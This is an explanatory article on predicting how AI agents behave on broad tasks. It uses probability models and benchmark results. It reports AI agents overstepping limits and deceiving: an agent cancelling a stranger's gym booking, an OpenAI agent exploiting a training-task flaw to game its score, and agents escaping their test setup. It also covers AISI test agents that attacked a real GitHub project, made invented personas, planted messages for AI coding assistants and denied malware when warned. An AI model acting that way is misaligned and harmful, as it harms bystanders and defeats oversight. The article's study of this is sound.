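# Predicting how frontier AI agents behave on broad, open-ended tasks

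## What it means to predict an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to act over many steps without a person approving each one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that agents are distinctive because they keep working after the human has stepped away. Companies and private users now give them jobs that take hours or days, such as rewriting a large program, researching a market or managing someone's bookings.

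People who give an agent such a task want to know beforehand what it will do, as do the developer deciding whether to release the model and the outside bodies that examine it. The usual method is to watch the agent on trial tasks and extrapolate. This method has failed publicly several times, most conspicuously in 2026, when agents undergoing security testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. A much smaller case shows the same difficulty and is simple enough to describe in full.

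### A place in a Pilates class

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported that a man named Andrew had asked his agent to get him a place in a popular class at his gym (a Pilates class, according to Anadolu). The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account. The agent booked the class. It also found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and the agent moved him up to third by cancelling the place of the stranger at the top. When Andrew told the agent to undo this, it couldn't, because the software let one customer remove another from the list but not put them back.

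The model here was Anthropic's Claude. It ran in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Andrew's harness was OpenClaw, an open-source program that users can connect to any model they choose. The environment is everything the agent can observe or affect during a task. Here it included the booking software, Andrew's phone and accounts, and the stranger on the waiting list, who did not know they were involved. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and the trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in a run. In this case, the trajectory consisted of Andrew's request, each page the agent read, each command it sent to the gym's software, and each reply it received.

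The accounts disagree about whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked about moving up the list. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts it before, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* put it after. If the request came first, Andrew had asked for something that no legitimate feature of the site offered, and the security researcher Florian Roth has argued on those grounds that the story is misleading. If the cancellation came first, the agent removed a stranger from a list as an experiment that nobody had suggested. A complete log would settle the question, but the press accounts quote only a few messages. The story also rests largely on Andrew's word, because the software company would not discuss specific security matters with the ABC and Anthropic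 did not reply, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often such things happen.

### Narrow tasks and broad tasks

A programmer might tell an agent to make a failing test pass, while a shopkeeper might tell one to run the shop at a profit. The test is a short automatic check that some piece of code does its job.

The programmer's instruction largely determines the method, which is to find the fault and edit the code. The agent is limited mostly by what it can access, which is usually a copy of the project and little else. Checking the result takes seconds because the test either passes or fails. The agent still has some choice, and could for example rewrite the test instead of the code, but a reviewer can see that in the changed lines.

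The shopkeeper's agent has a broad task, one that states a goal but leaves the method, and often the limits, to the agent. It has to pick suppliers, set prices, answer complaints and decide whether to advertise. The shopkeeper may mention two or three limits and will assume the rest, which come from law, contracts, custom and ordinary decency. Success is measured by how much money the shop has made at the end of the month, and that figure is the same whether the money came from good purchasing or from cheating a supplier. Someone has to go through the records to tell the difference.

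Andrew's request was short but broad by this measure, because he named a goal without specifying a method or any limits. The Next Web reports that the technology writer Lawrence Bonk asked whether Andrew was supposed to request a gym class "without any hacking". Another journalist, Graham Barlow, now adds a line to every instruction he gives an agent, telling it to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible step without asking. That line would probably have saved the stranger's place. It would not help much with the shop, where an "ordinary user" is hard to picture and many steps, including every sale, are irreversible.

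A developer also cannot write all the limits down in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way someone might use a system. A broad task puts the agent in such a setting even when the user and the wording stay the same.

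### Success, method and forbidden actions

Predicting an agent's behaviour can mean at least three things: predicting whether the agent will succeed, how it will go about the task, or whether it will do something its operator (the person or organisation running it) would forbid.

A forecaster could get one of these right and miss the others. Someone who predicted that Andrew's agent would get him into the class would have been right but learned nothing about the stranger. An agent can also fail at its task and do damage on the way. The security specialist Bruce Schneier described the general problem as "when the AI does the thing you want in a way you didn't want", and told Anadolu that the gym case was "a perfect example". A test that records only whether the agent completed its task would count a run like the gym one as a pass.

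Some notation keeps these apart. Write a trajectory as

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_L, a_L),$$

where each $o_t$ is something the agent observes and each $a_t$ is the action that follows. Language models generate their output partly at random, and environments vary too, so the same agent with the same task can produce different trajectories on different days. Its behaviour is therefore a probability distribution over trajectories,

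$$P(\tau \mid M, H, T, E),$$

given the model $M$, the harness $H$, the task $T$ and the environment $E$. The distribution builds up one step at a time. The environment supplies an observation, the harness passes some version of it to the model, the model produces an action, the harness carries it out, and the environment changes in response. An unusual turn at step 5 alters everything the model sees from step 6 onwards.

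Let $S$ be the set of trajectories that count as success and $F$ the set of those that contain an action the operator would forbid. Predicting success means estimating $P(\tau \in S)$, the total probability of the trajectories in $S$. Predicting forbidden actions means estimating $P(\tau \in F)$. Predicting the method requires a more detailed estimate, either of the whole distribution or at least of the probability of each broad kind of approach. $S$ and $F$ can overlap, and Andrew's run, if it went as he described, is in both.

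For a narrow task, an evaluator can usually write a program that checks whether $\tau \in S$, but checking whether $\tau \in F$ is harder. The shopkeeper has no list of forbidden actions and would judge them only if she saw them, and Andrew objected to the cancellation only after it had happened. Any estimate of $P(\tau \in F)$ therefore depends on who decides what belongs in $F$, as well as on the agent.

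Discussions of what a model "is like" usually give too little attention to the environment. If the gym's software had blocked customers from cancelling each other's places, the same model, harness and task might have produced an attempt and an error message. The stranger would have kept the place, and anyone checking only the waiting list would have seen nothing wrong.

### Capability and propensity

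Evaluators distinguish capability, what an agent can do when it tries, from propensity, what it tends to do when left to choose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the two in almost the same words. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows its definition of capability from philosophy: a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also separates competence, having the capability, from performance, showing it on a given occasion.

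Most testing has measured capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task is, by itself, little evidence of when the system will attempt it. Likewise, if an agent never tries to break into anything during 200 booking tasks, that is some evidence about its propensity to do so in booking tasks, but almost none about whether it could.

An agent's propensity to take some action X, such as breaking into a computer system, cannot exceed its capability to do so. Its capability score is roughly the highest probability of X that an evaluator can obtain in a given environment by choosing the harness and instructions for that purpose. Its propensity is the probability of X in the same environment under the harness and instructions that people ordinarily use. If a model cannot do X, nobody needs to worry about how often it will, and people relied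 heavily on this argument for weak models. But if a strong model succeeds at a certain kind of break-in 80% of the time when told to try, we can conclude only that the rate in ordinary use is between 0 and 80%. Even this upper limit holds only if the evaluator found the best harness and instructions, and Bengio and colleagues note experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

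Can anyone measure propensity with the same care? Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a formal model. They start from the standard treatment of capability in educational testing, where the chance of success on a question is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(k(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the question and $k$ the steepness of the curve. More ability never hurts. Propensities do not work like that, since a task can punish too much of a tendency as well as too little. The paper therefore gives each question a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ and multiplies two curves:

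$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(k(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(k(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the strength of the tendency and $A$ is a scaling factor that brings the peak up to 1. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the formula turns back into the one for capability.

Their example is a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, and a 1% chance of \$500. On average these are worth \$10, \$15 and \$5. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance of \$500, an over-cautious one takes the certain \$10, and only a chooser in between takes the 50% chance of \$30, which is the best option.

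The team pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond their knowledge, and then tested them. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. This is encouraging, but the purpose-built questions were multiple choice with three options, and were deliberately easy so that ability would not affect the answers. Answering them is very different from carrying out an open-ended task such as running a shop for a month.

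Two points do seem to carry over to agents. The first is that a tendency is good or bad only relative to a situation. The readiness to probe for weaknesses that makes an agent useful to a security team is also what lost the stranger a place in the queue. The second is that a tendency is not fixed in the model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* describes using the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any request, to move a model up and down the battery's scales. The system prompt is part of the harness, so a propensity measured in one harness may not hold in another.

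### From the test to the deployment

A test is a sample. An evaluator sets up a test environment $E_{\text{test}}$, lets the agent make $n$ runs, and finds a forbidden action in $m$ of them. The observed rate $\hat{p} = m/n$ estimates $p_{\text{test}}$, the probability of a forbidden action in that environment. What everyone wants to know is $p_{\text{dep}}$, the probability in the deployment environment $E_{\text{dep}}$, where the agent will actually work. The error splits into two parts:

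$$\hat{p} - p_{\text{dep}} = (\hat{p} - p_{\text{test}}) + (p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{dep}}).$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more runs. The second is the difference between the two environments, which more runs in the test environment don't reduce. A thousand flawless bookings on a mock gym website whose software has no holes give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves on that site, but they don't show how it would behave on a site that has holes. The harness and the tasks usually change between test and deployment as well, which adds to the second bracket.

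*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that tests may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives of the real setting, and the ways components combine there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the setting itself can change. An organisation that controls every agent in a system can simulate the system fairly well. Once its agent deals with those of other organisations, the organisation has to guess how they will behave or arrange joint tests with their owners. In an open environment, the set of agents it might meet is unbounded and keeps changing, so test results become outdated. The paper concludes that the more uncertain the conditions are, the more evaluation has to rely on what the agent is capable of. This is little help when the model is strong, because it is capable of too much for evaluators to rule out many behaviours.

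Bengio and colleagues conclude that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks (standardised tests) as more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

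Both examples concern what models say in conversation. For agents, Bengio and colleagues say only that evaluations face similar limitations, and their evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 security incidents. Their verdict is probably too favourable for long runs with real tools. A user can see and question an error in conversation, but an agent may act on its own mistake many times before anyone looks. The survey also attributes part of the gap to the variety of ways people use these systems, which is too great for anyone to design tests for every failure. Better benchmarks would not remove this problem. On a broad task, much of that variety arises within a single run.

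## How longer and broader tasks multiply the possible outcomes

An agent with ten plausible choices at each of 50 steps can produce $10^{50}$ trajectories, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Testing will never cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

That count overstates the difficulty of prediction, because agents do not choose at random among the ten options. If an agent makes its most likely choice nine times out of ten, its most common trajectory over 50 steps has a probability of $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, and occurs about once in 190 runs. A forecaster who knew the most likely choice at every step would still be wrong about the complete run 99.5% of the time.

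Many differences between trajectories don't matter, such as whether the agent reads the calendar before or after the email. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents five times on each task and found that the agents chose similar types of action each time but varied more in the order. An operator needs to know how likely a trajectory is to contain something unwanted, which depends heavily on the length of the run.

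### Small risks over many steps

Let $p$ be the chance that a step contains an unwanted action, and assume for now that $p$ is the same at every step whatever came before. The agent gets through one step cleanly with probability $1-p$ and through $T$ steps with probability $(1-p)^T$, so

$$P(\text{at least one unwanted action}) = 1-(1-p)^T.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, or one step in 10,000, this comes to 0.5% for a run of 50 steps and 39% for a run of 5,000. To keep the longer run below 1%, a developer would have to reduce $p$ to about two steps in a million.

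The formula also shows how little short tests reveal about long runs. An evaluator who runs 100 tests of 50 steps each sees 5,000 steps in total and has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The same agent would do something unwanted in 39% of 5,000-step tasks in deployment.

Real steps are not independent, however. In one everyday task from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find a restaurant that everyone at a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that someone has booked the whole restaurant that evening. An agent that trusts the listing might spend its next dozen steps checking the menu, prices and travel times for a restaurant its user can't get into. Each of those steps would be sensible given the one before.

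The exact version of the formula allows for this:

$$P(\text{at least one unwanted action}) = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-q_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the chance of an unwanted action at step $t$ in a run that has been clean until then. The simple formula assumes that $q_t$ never changes. If unwanted actions come in clusters, that assumption can be badly wrong. Take two agents that both average one unwanted action per 10,000 steps, or one for every two runs of 5,000 steps. If the first agent's mistakes fall at random, they spoil 39% of its runs. The second agent takes a wrong turn early in 1% of its runs, commits 50 unwanted actions in each of those, and behaves perfectly in the rest. Someone who knew only the average rate could not tell the two apart, although one of them misbehaves in 39 times as many runs.

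Agents also recover from errors, so a long task can still succeed even when some error is almost certain. Suppose an agent goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and, once on the wrong track, gets back with probability 0.2 at each step. Over 500 steps, it has a more than 99% chance of going wrong at least once. But in the long run it spends only $0.01/(0.01+0.2)$, or about 5%, of its time on the wrong track, and this share does not grow with the length of the run.

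There is some evidence that agents do recover. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools and logins fail at random 20% of the time, most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. But those faults are fairly easy to notice, because a broken tool usually returns an error message or nothing. An out-of-date restaurant listing is harder to notice because it looks like any other listing.

The ability to recover from mistakes improves an agent's chance of success more than its safety. If an unwanted action is irreversible, as it was when Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's place at the gym, noticing it ten steps later does not undo it. For such actions, what matters is the chance that at least one occurs, which rises with every extra step on which $q_t$ is above zero.

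### The same task, run again

The most direct way to see how much an agent's behaviour varies is to give it the same task several times without changing anything. Koc and colleagues did this with 100 tasks based on about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They used a model to help group similar requests, and developers turned the common types into tasks. Each task comes with a workspace of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and other files (a median of 188), some of them out of date or contradictory.

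Twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at every combination. One model could not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. For 90 of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked each result against a list of correctness and safety criteria, typically seven or eight in total, and a run passed only if it met all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the twelve models tested, so it graded its own runs too.

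The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. It passed 48.8% of the tasks all three times and failed 24.9% all three times. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, it would have passed only 24% ($0.625^3$) of the tasks all three times and failed 5% all three times. So the result depended mostly on the task. On the remaining 26.3% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed some attempts and failed others under identical conditions. The average share of tasks with such mixed results, across all models and harnesses, was 33%.

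Some of this inconsistency comes from the grader. When Koc and colleagues had the AI judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The grading is also strict enough that a small omission can fail an attempt. In the dinner task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, mainly because the others didn't name the files behind their choice, which the user had asked for.

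MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers, avoids inconsistent judging by using fixed scripts to inspect the machine afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), the best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times, so it solved about 27% in some tries but not others. The similarity to GPT-6 Astra's figure is partly chance, since the tasks and the number of tries differ, but the grader is unlikely to explain most of the variation when fixed scripts give a similar result.

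Changing the harness had little effect on the average score in ShellBench. The mean pass rate ranged from 42.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, the harness that Andrew used. (Six of the paper's authors maintain OpenClaw, though it beat the next harness by only 0.01 percentage points.) The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness for 0.36%. The spread between very weak and very strong models inflates the model's share. Among the five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 8.2 points lower in Claude Code than its own average.

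A harness can make a much bigger difference when it changes what the model can do. On MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks on the first try in OpenClaw, but 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The benchmark's developers attribute most of OpenClaw's advantage to its library of ready-made recipes for common chores, and the advantage disappeared on tasks without a recipe.

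The models worked differently across harnesses even where their scores barely changed. In Claude Code, they read 61% more text from files and made 59% more tool calls than their own averages across harnesses. The three OpenAI models made between 144% and 184% more tool calls. A forecast of whether an agent would succeed could therefore hold in a different harness while a forecast of what it would do during the task did not.

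Of all runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of the twelve models, at 9.4%. The choice of harness again mattered little. Among the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement. In a task about a clinic appointment, for example, the agent can use a private calendar entry to find a suitable time but must not disclose the entry in its reply.

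These percentages are not rates of harm, because an agent can fail a safety criterion by leaving something out. The safety criterion that agents failed most often in the public part of the benchmark requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that never mentions the child fails it. Koc and colleagues interpret six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that part as partly measuring completeness. Human annotators also rechecked a sample of the judge's verdicts, and they confirmed only 10 of 17 safety failures and overturned 3 of 84 passes. Because passes are much more common than failures, the two kinds of mistake may roughly cancel out.

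Newer models pass more tasks, but their consistency has improved much less. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and $\tau$-bench, which simulates customer service. They borrowed their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split it into four parts with twelve measures between them:

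- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result by a similar route at a similar cost;
- robustness to faulty tools, altered data formats and rephrased instructions;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is.

For the consistency of results they use

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_i-1)^2,$$

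where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of the five runs in which the agent completed task $i$. Five passes or five failures score 1, four passes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved far less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on $\tau$-bench and barely at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

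Part of the lag comes from how the consistency score works. A model that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score of 1. If its successor solves the task three times out of five, it scores only 0.04, even though most users would prefer it. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and another harness might have given different results.

Safety improved more than consistency, and the newest models broke the rules of $\tau$-bench much less often than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1%.

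After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its work. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at giving lower confidence to the runs that failed. An operator can therefore use stated confidence to estimate roughly how many of 100 runs will fail, but not to decide which ones to check.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

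A mistake that an agent makes every time is easy to predict once someone has seen it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of models' error is of this repeatable kind. They use a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

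In the coding experiments, the target is for the agent's code to pass every automatic test. Consider one such test, which the code passes in a fraction $s$ of attempts. The decomposition becomes

$$1-s = (1-s)^2 + s(1-s),$$

and the error-incoherence works out as $s$ itself. A test that the code never passes is all bias. For a test that it passes 90% of the time, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance.

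The team collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because models reason longer on harder questions, the team also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had more incoherent errors, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

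Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest. Doubling the number of answers averaged per question halved the variance, as theory predicts. An agent acting in the real world can rarely average over several attempts, because it can't reset the world between them. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance will therefore tend to build up over a run unless something corrects it. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

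The paper drew heavy criticism on the forum LessWrong, where a user called RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a share of error does not measure the error's size. A model that almost never goes wrong can still score as highly incoherent. In the coding example, a test that the code passes 99.9% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.999. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing how much its results vary in absolute terms, and this variation can shrink while its share of the error grows.

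Replying under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author also acknowledged that the paper had not studied whether the errors within a single run were consistent with each other. This is a serious gap for agents, because an agent might pursue a mistaken plan methodically for hours, then adopt a different mistaken plan on the next run. Its errors would count as incoherent across runs, even though each run would look purposeful to the people it affected.

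*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions: more answers may be defensible by a long argument than by a short one. If so, answers would vary more with longer reasoning because of the questions rather than the models. This objection matters less for forecasting, since a forecaster can use the correlation whatever its cause.

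Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes agents that lose track of information they read early on, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have all the information they need but judge badly. It suggests repeating the crucial information just before the decision to see which failures disappear, but doesn't report trying this.

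The link between length and variance is probably real for the models and tasks in the study. But those models all date from 2025, and most of the experiments used questions with a fixed right answer, so the study gives little idea of how much results would vary on a broad, day-long task.

### Averages are easier to predict than single runs

Variation between runs mostly cancels out in a large enough total, just as an insurer can forecast next year's claims without knowing who will crash. In ShellBench, about a third of the tasks passed on some of three attempts and failed on others. Yet Koc and colleagues found that the overall pass rate of a given model and harness typically varied by only about two percentage points across the three attempts.

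Agents also tend to fail in the same places. The ten safety criteria that agents failed most often accounted for 39% of all safety failures. In one task about freight bills, 40% of the attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Someone who had seen several models make that mistake would have good reason to check for it in the next one. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, a study of simulated workplace tasks, found that failures cluster by capability level, so knowing roughly how strong a model is helps predict what kind of mistake it will make.

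The best-known trend in agents' average performance comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

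METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It had already put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued at the same pace among the strongest models.

Even a perfectly regular trend would be little help in predicting a single run. At the 50% horizon, an agent is as likely to fail as to succeed. Success is more predictable on much shorter tasks, but perhaps only when they are very short. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, as in the simple compounding formula, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failure rates are not constant, so the true figure could be well above or below that. The time horizon also measures only success, not how often an agent does something along the way that its operator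 would forbid.

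## Actions the designers intended and actions the environment allows

An agent can take a forbidden action only if its environment makes that action possible. Predicting such actions therefore requires some idea of what the agent could do in its environment, including things nobody planned for.

The designers of a task have certain acceptable ways of doing it in mind, and these make up the intended action space. The actual action space is everything the agent can in fact carry out, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Both change during a run, because each action alters the situation. If $I_t$ is the intended action space at step $t$ and $A_t$ the actual one, the gap between them is

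$$G_t = A_t \setminus I_t,$$

the set of actions that the agent could take at that step and that the designers did not have in mind. An action in $G_t$ is out of scope. Andrew's agent took one when it removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list, since the software accepted a command that the gym presumably never meant customers to have.

Some actions outside the intended action space are welcome. If an agent finds a faster way to sort a company's records that nobody had thought of, its operator will probably be pleased. In its August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its own agents, OpenAI observes that hidden shortcuts can be what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to separate welcome actions from unwelcome ones during training.

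The opposite difference, $I_t \setminus A_t$, is the set of actions that the designers intended but the environment does not allow, such as opening a web page from a machine with no internet connection. If every intended route to the goal depends on such an action, the agent can succeed only by going out of scope. Some agents at OpenAI were in this position in July 2026. In the same month, the instructions given to some agents at the UK AI Security Institute wrongly implied that those agents were in this position too.

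### Why nobody can list an agent's options

A cash machine has a dozen or so buttons, and its designers can think through what each one does. A command line accepts text, and the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard can form about $10^{198}$ different lines of 100 characters, although nearly all of them would only produce an error message.

A single command can start a program that the agent has just written, so the actual action space includes whatever any program could do on that machine. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever do a given thing, such as delete a file. A reviewer can usually work this out for one short program, but not in advance for every program an agent might write.

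A network connection adds other people's machines to the environment. Each machine has its own functions and faults, and its owners change it without telling the test's designers. An agent can also combine services that are harmless on their own. OpenAI reports that during the July break-in, agents chained freely available web tools in unexpected ways to get information they could not request directly.

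Designers can instead list what they allow and block everything else, which is common practice in computer security. This blocks many actions, but each item on the list still permits a range of actions. OpenAI's test environment let agents reach an internal store of software packages so they could install the tools they needed. The agents used that service to leave notes for each other, reach the public internet and eventually take control of the service itself.

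### Five sources of the gap

The simplest source is an unstated limit, like most of those the shopkeeper took for granted. An agent may or may not stay within such a limit, and the designers often find out only when it acts.

Designers can also state a limit without enforcing it. An instruction not to use the internet removes internet use from $I_t$ but leaves it in $A_t$, so whether the agent uses the internet depends on its propensity to comply. The gym's limit on how far ahead customers could book was also stated but not enforced.

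Other actions become possible through a flaw nobody knew about. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a fault in the setup that gave it direct access to the hidden copy, and submitted a duplicate of it. The scoring program rewarded this as a success, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

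Permitted steps can together produce a forbidden result, which is harder to guard against because no single step is wrong. In ShellBench's clinic task, the agent is allowed to read the private calendar entry and to write to the clinic. A filter that checks each action $a_t$ separately could miss a reply that disclosed the entry, because the relation between the two steps makes the trajectory $\tau$ unacceptable.

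The fifth source is other people or agents whom the agent can enlist. A programmer's agent may be unable to approve its own software changes, but it can write to someone who can. Its actual action space then includes, with some probability, anything it can persuade that person to do. Network controls can stop a message from reaching someone, but they can't affect how the person responds to a message that arrives.

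### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered several of these sources in a single evaluation between 25 and 28 July 2026, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). The agents had to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a designated system and retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. The designated systems were in cyber ranges, which simulate the networks of real organisations. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one and carried out 122 runs across the two, using seven models.

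Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. It had also given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a skilled human attacker would.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found in the agent's logs that it had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A review of all 122 runs then found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single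 run.

The most serious actions belonged to one sequence. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces a timeline of it from AISI's technical paper, covering more than 34 hours. An agent running on Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, created a second account for an invented person to vouch for the change, and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. It also left messages intended to make AI coding assistants run the code. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used the invented person to support the denial.

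A maintainer refused the change. Another person suspected that the code was malicious and opened it on a sealed-off system, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI has found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used them. One run could therefore change which actions were available to agents in later runs, even though AISI had started each run separately.

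AISI attributes this behavior to the agents' persistence in pursuing their assigned task, and names several contributing conditions. The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that no legitimate solution seemed to exist. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, who had read the technical paper, explains that agents on the harder range sometimes received the instructions for the other range. The misconfigured prompts cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents went out of scope even though they had the information needed to solve the challenge as intended.

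AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the alert came from monitoring set up for general security.

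Unlike most developers, AISI published the exact prompt. After reading it, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

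Someone who knew the setup might well have predicted that an agent would eventually attack outsiders. Predicting which runs would produce an attack was much harder, since agents stayed within scope in 112 of the 122 runs despite having the same kind of access. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The open connection made the attacks possible, but the choice of model seems to have greatly affected whether they happened. The size of that effect is unclear because the runs were not independent. Some agents built on what others had left behind, and only some had the misconfigured prompt.

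AISI cautions that it observed a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also does not know when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems.

AISI is adding to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had, and staff will have to justify internet access, which used to be the default. These measures reduce the set of actions the environment allows. New monitoring will be able to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they occur. AISI will also check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, so that an agent can succeed without taking actions the designers didn't intend. It is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an independent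 review with METR.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

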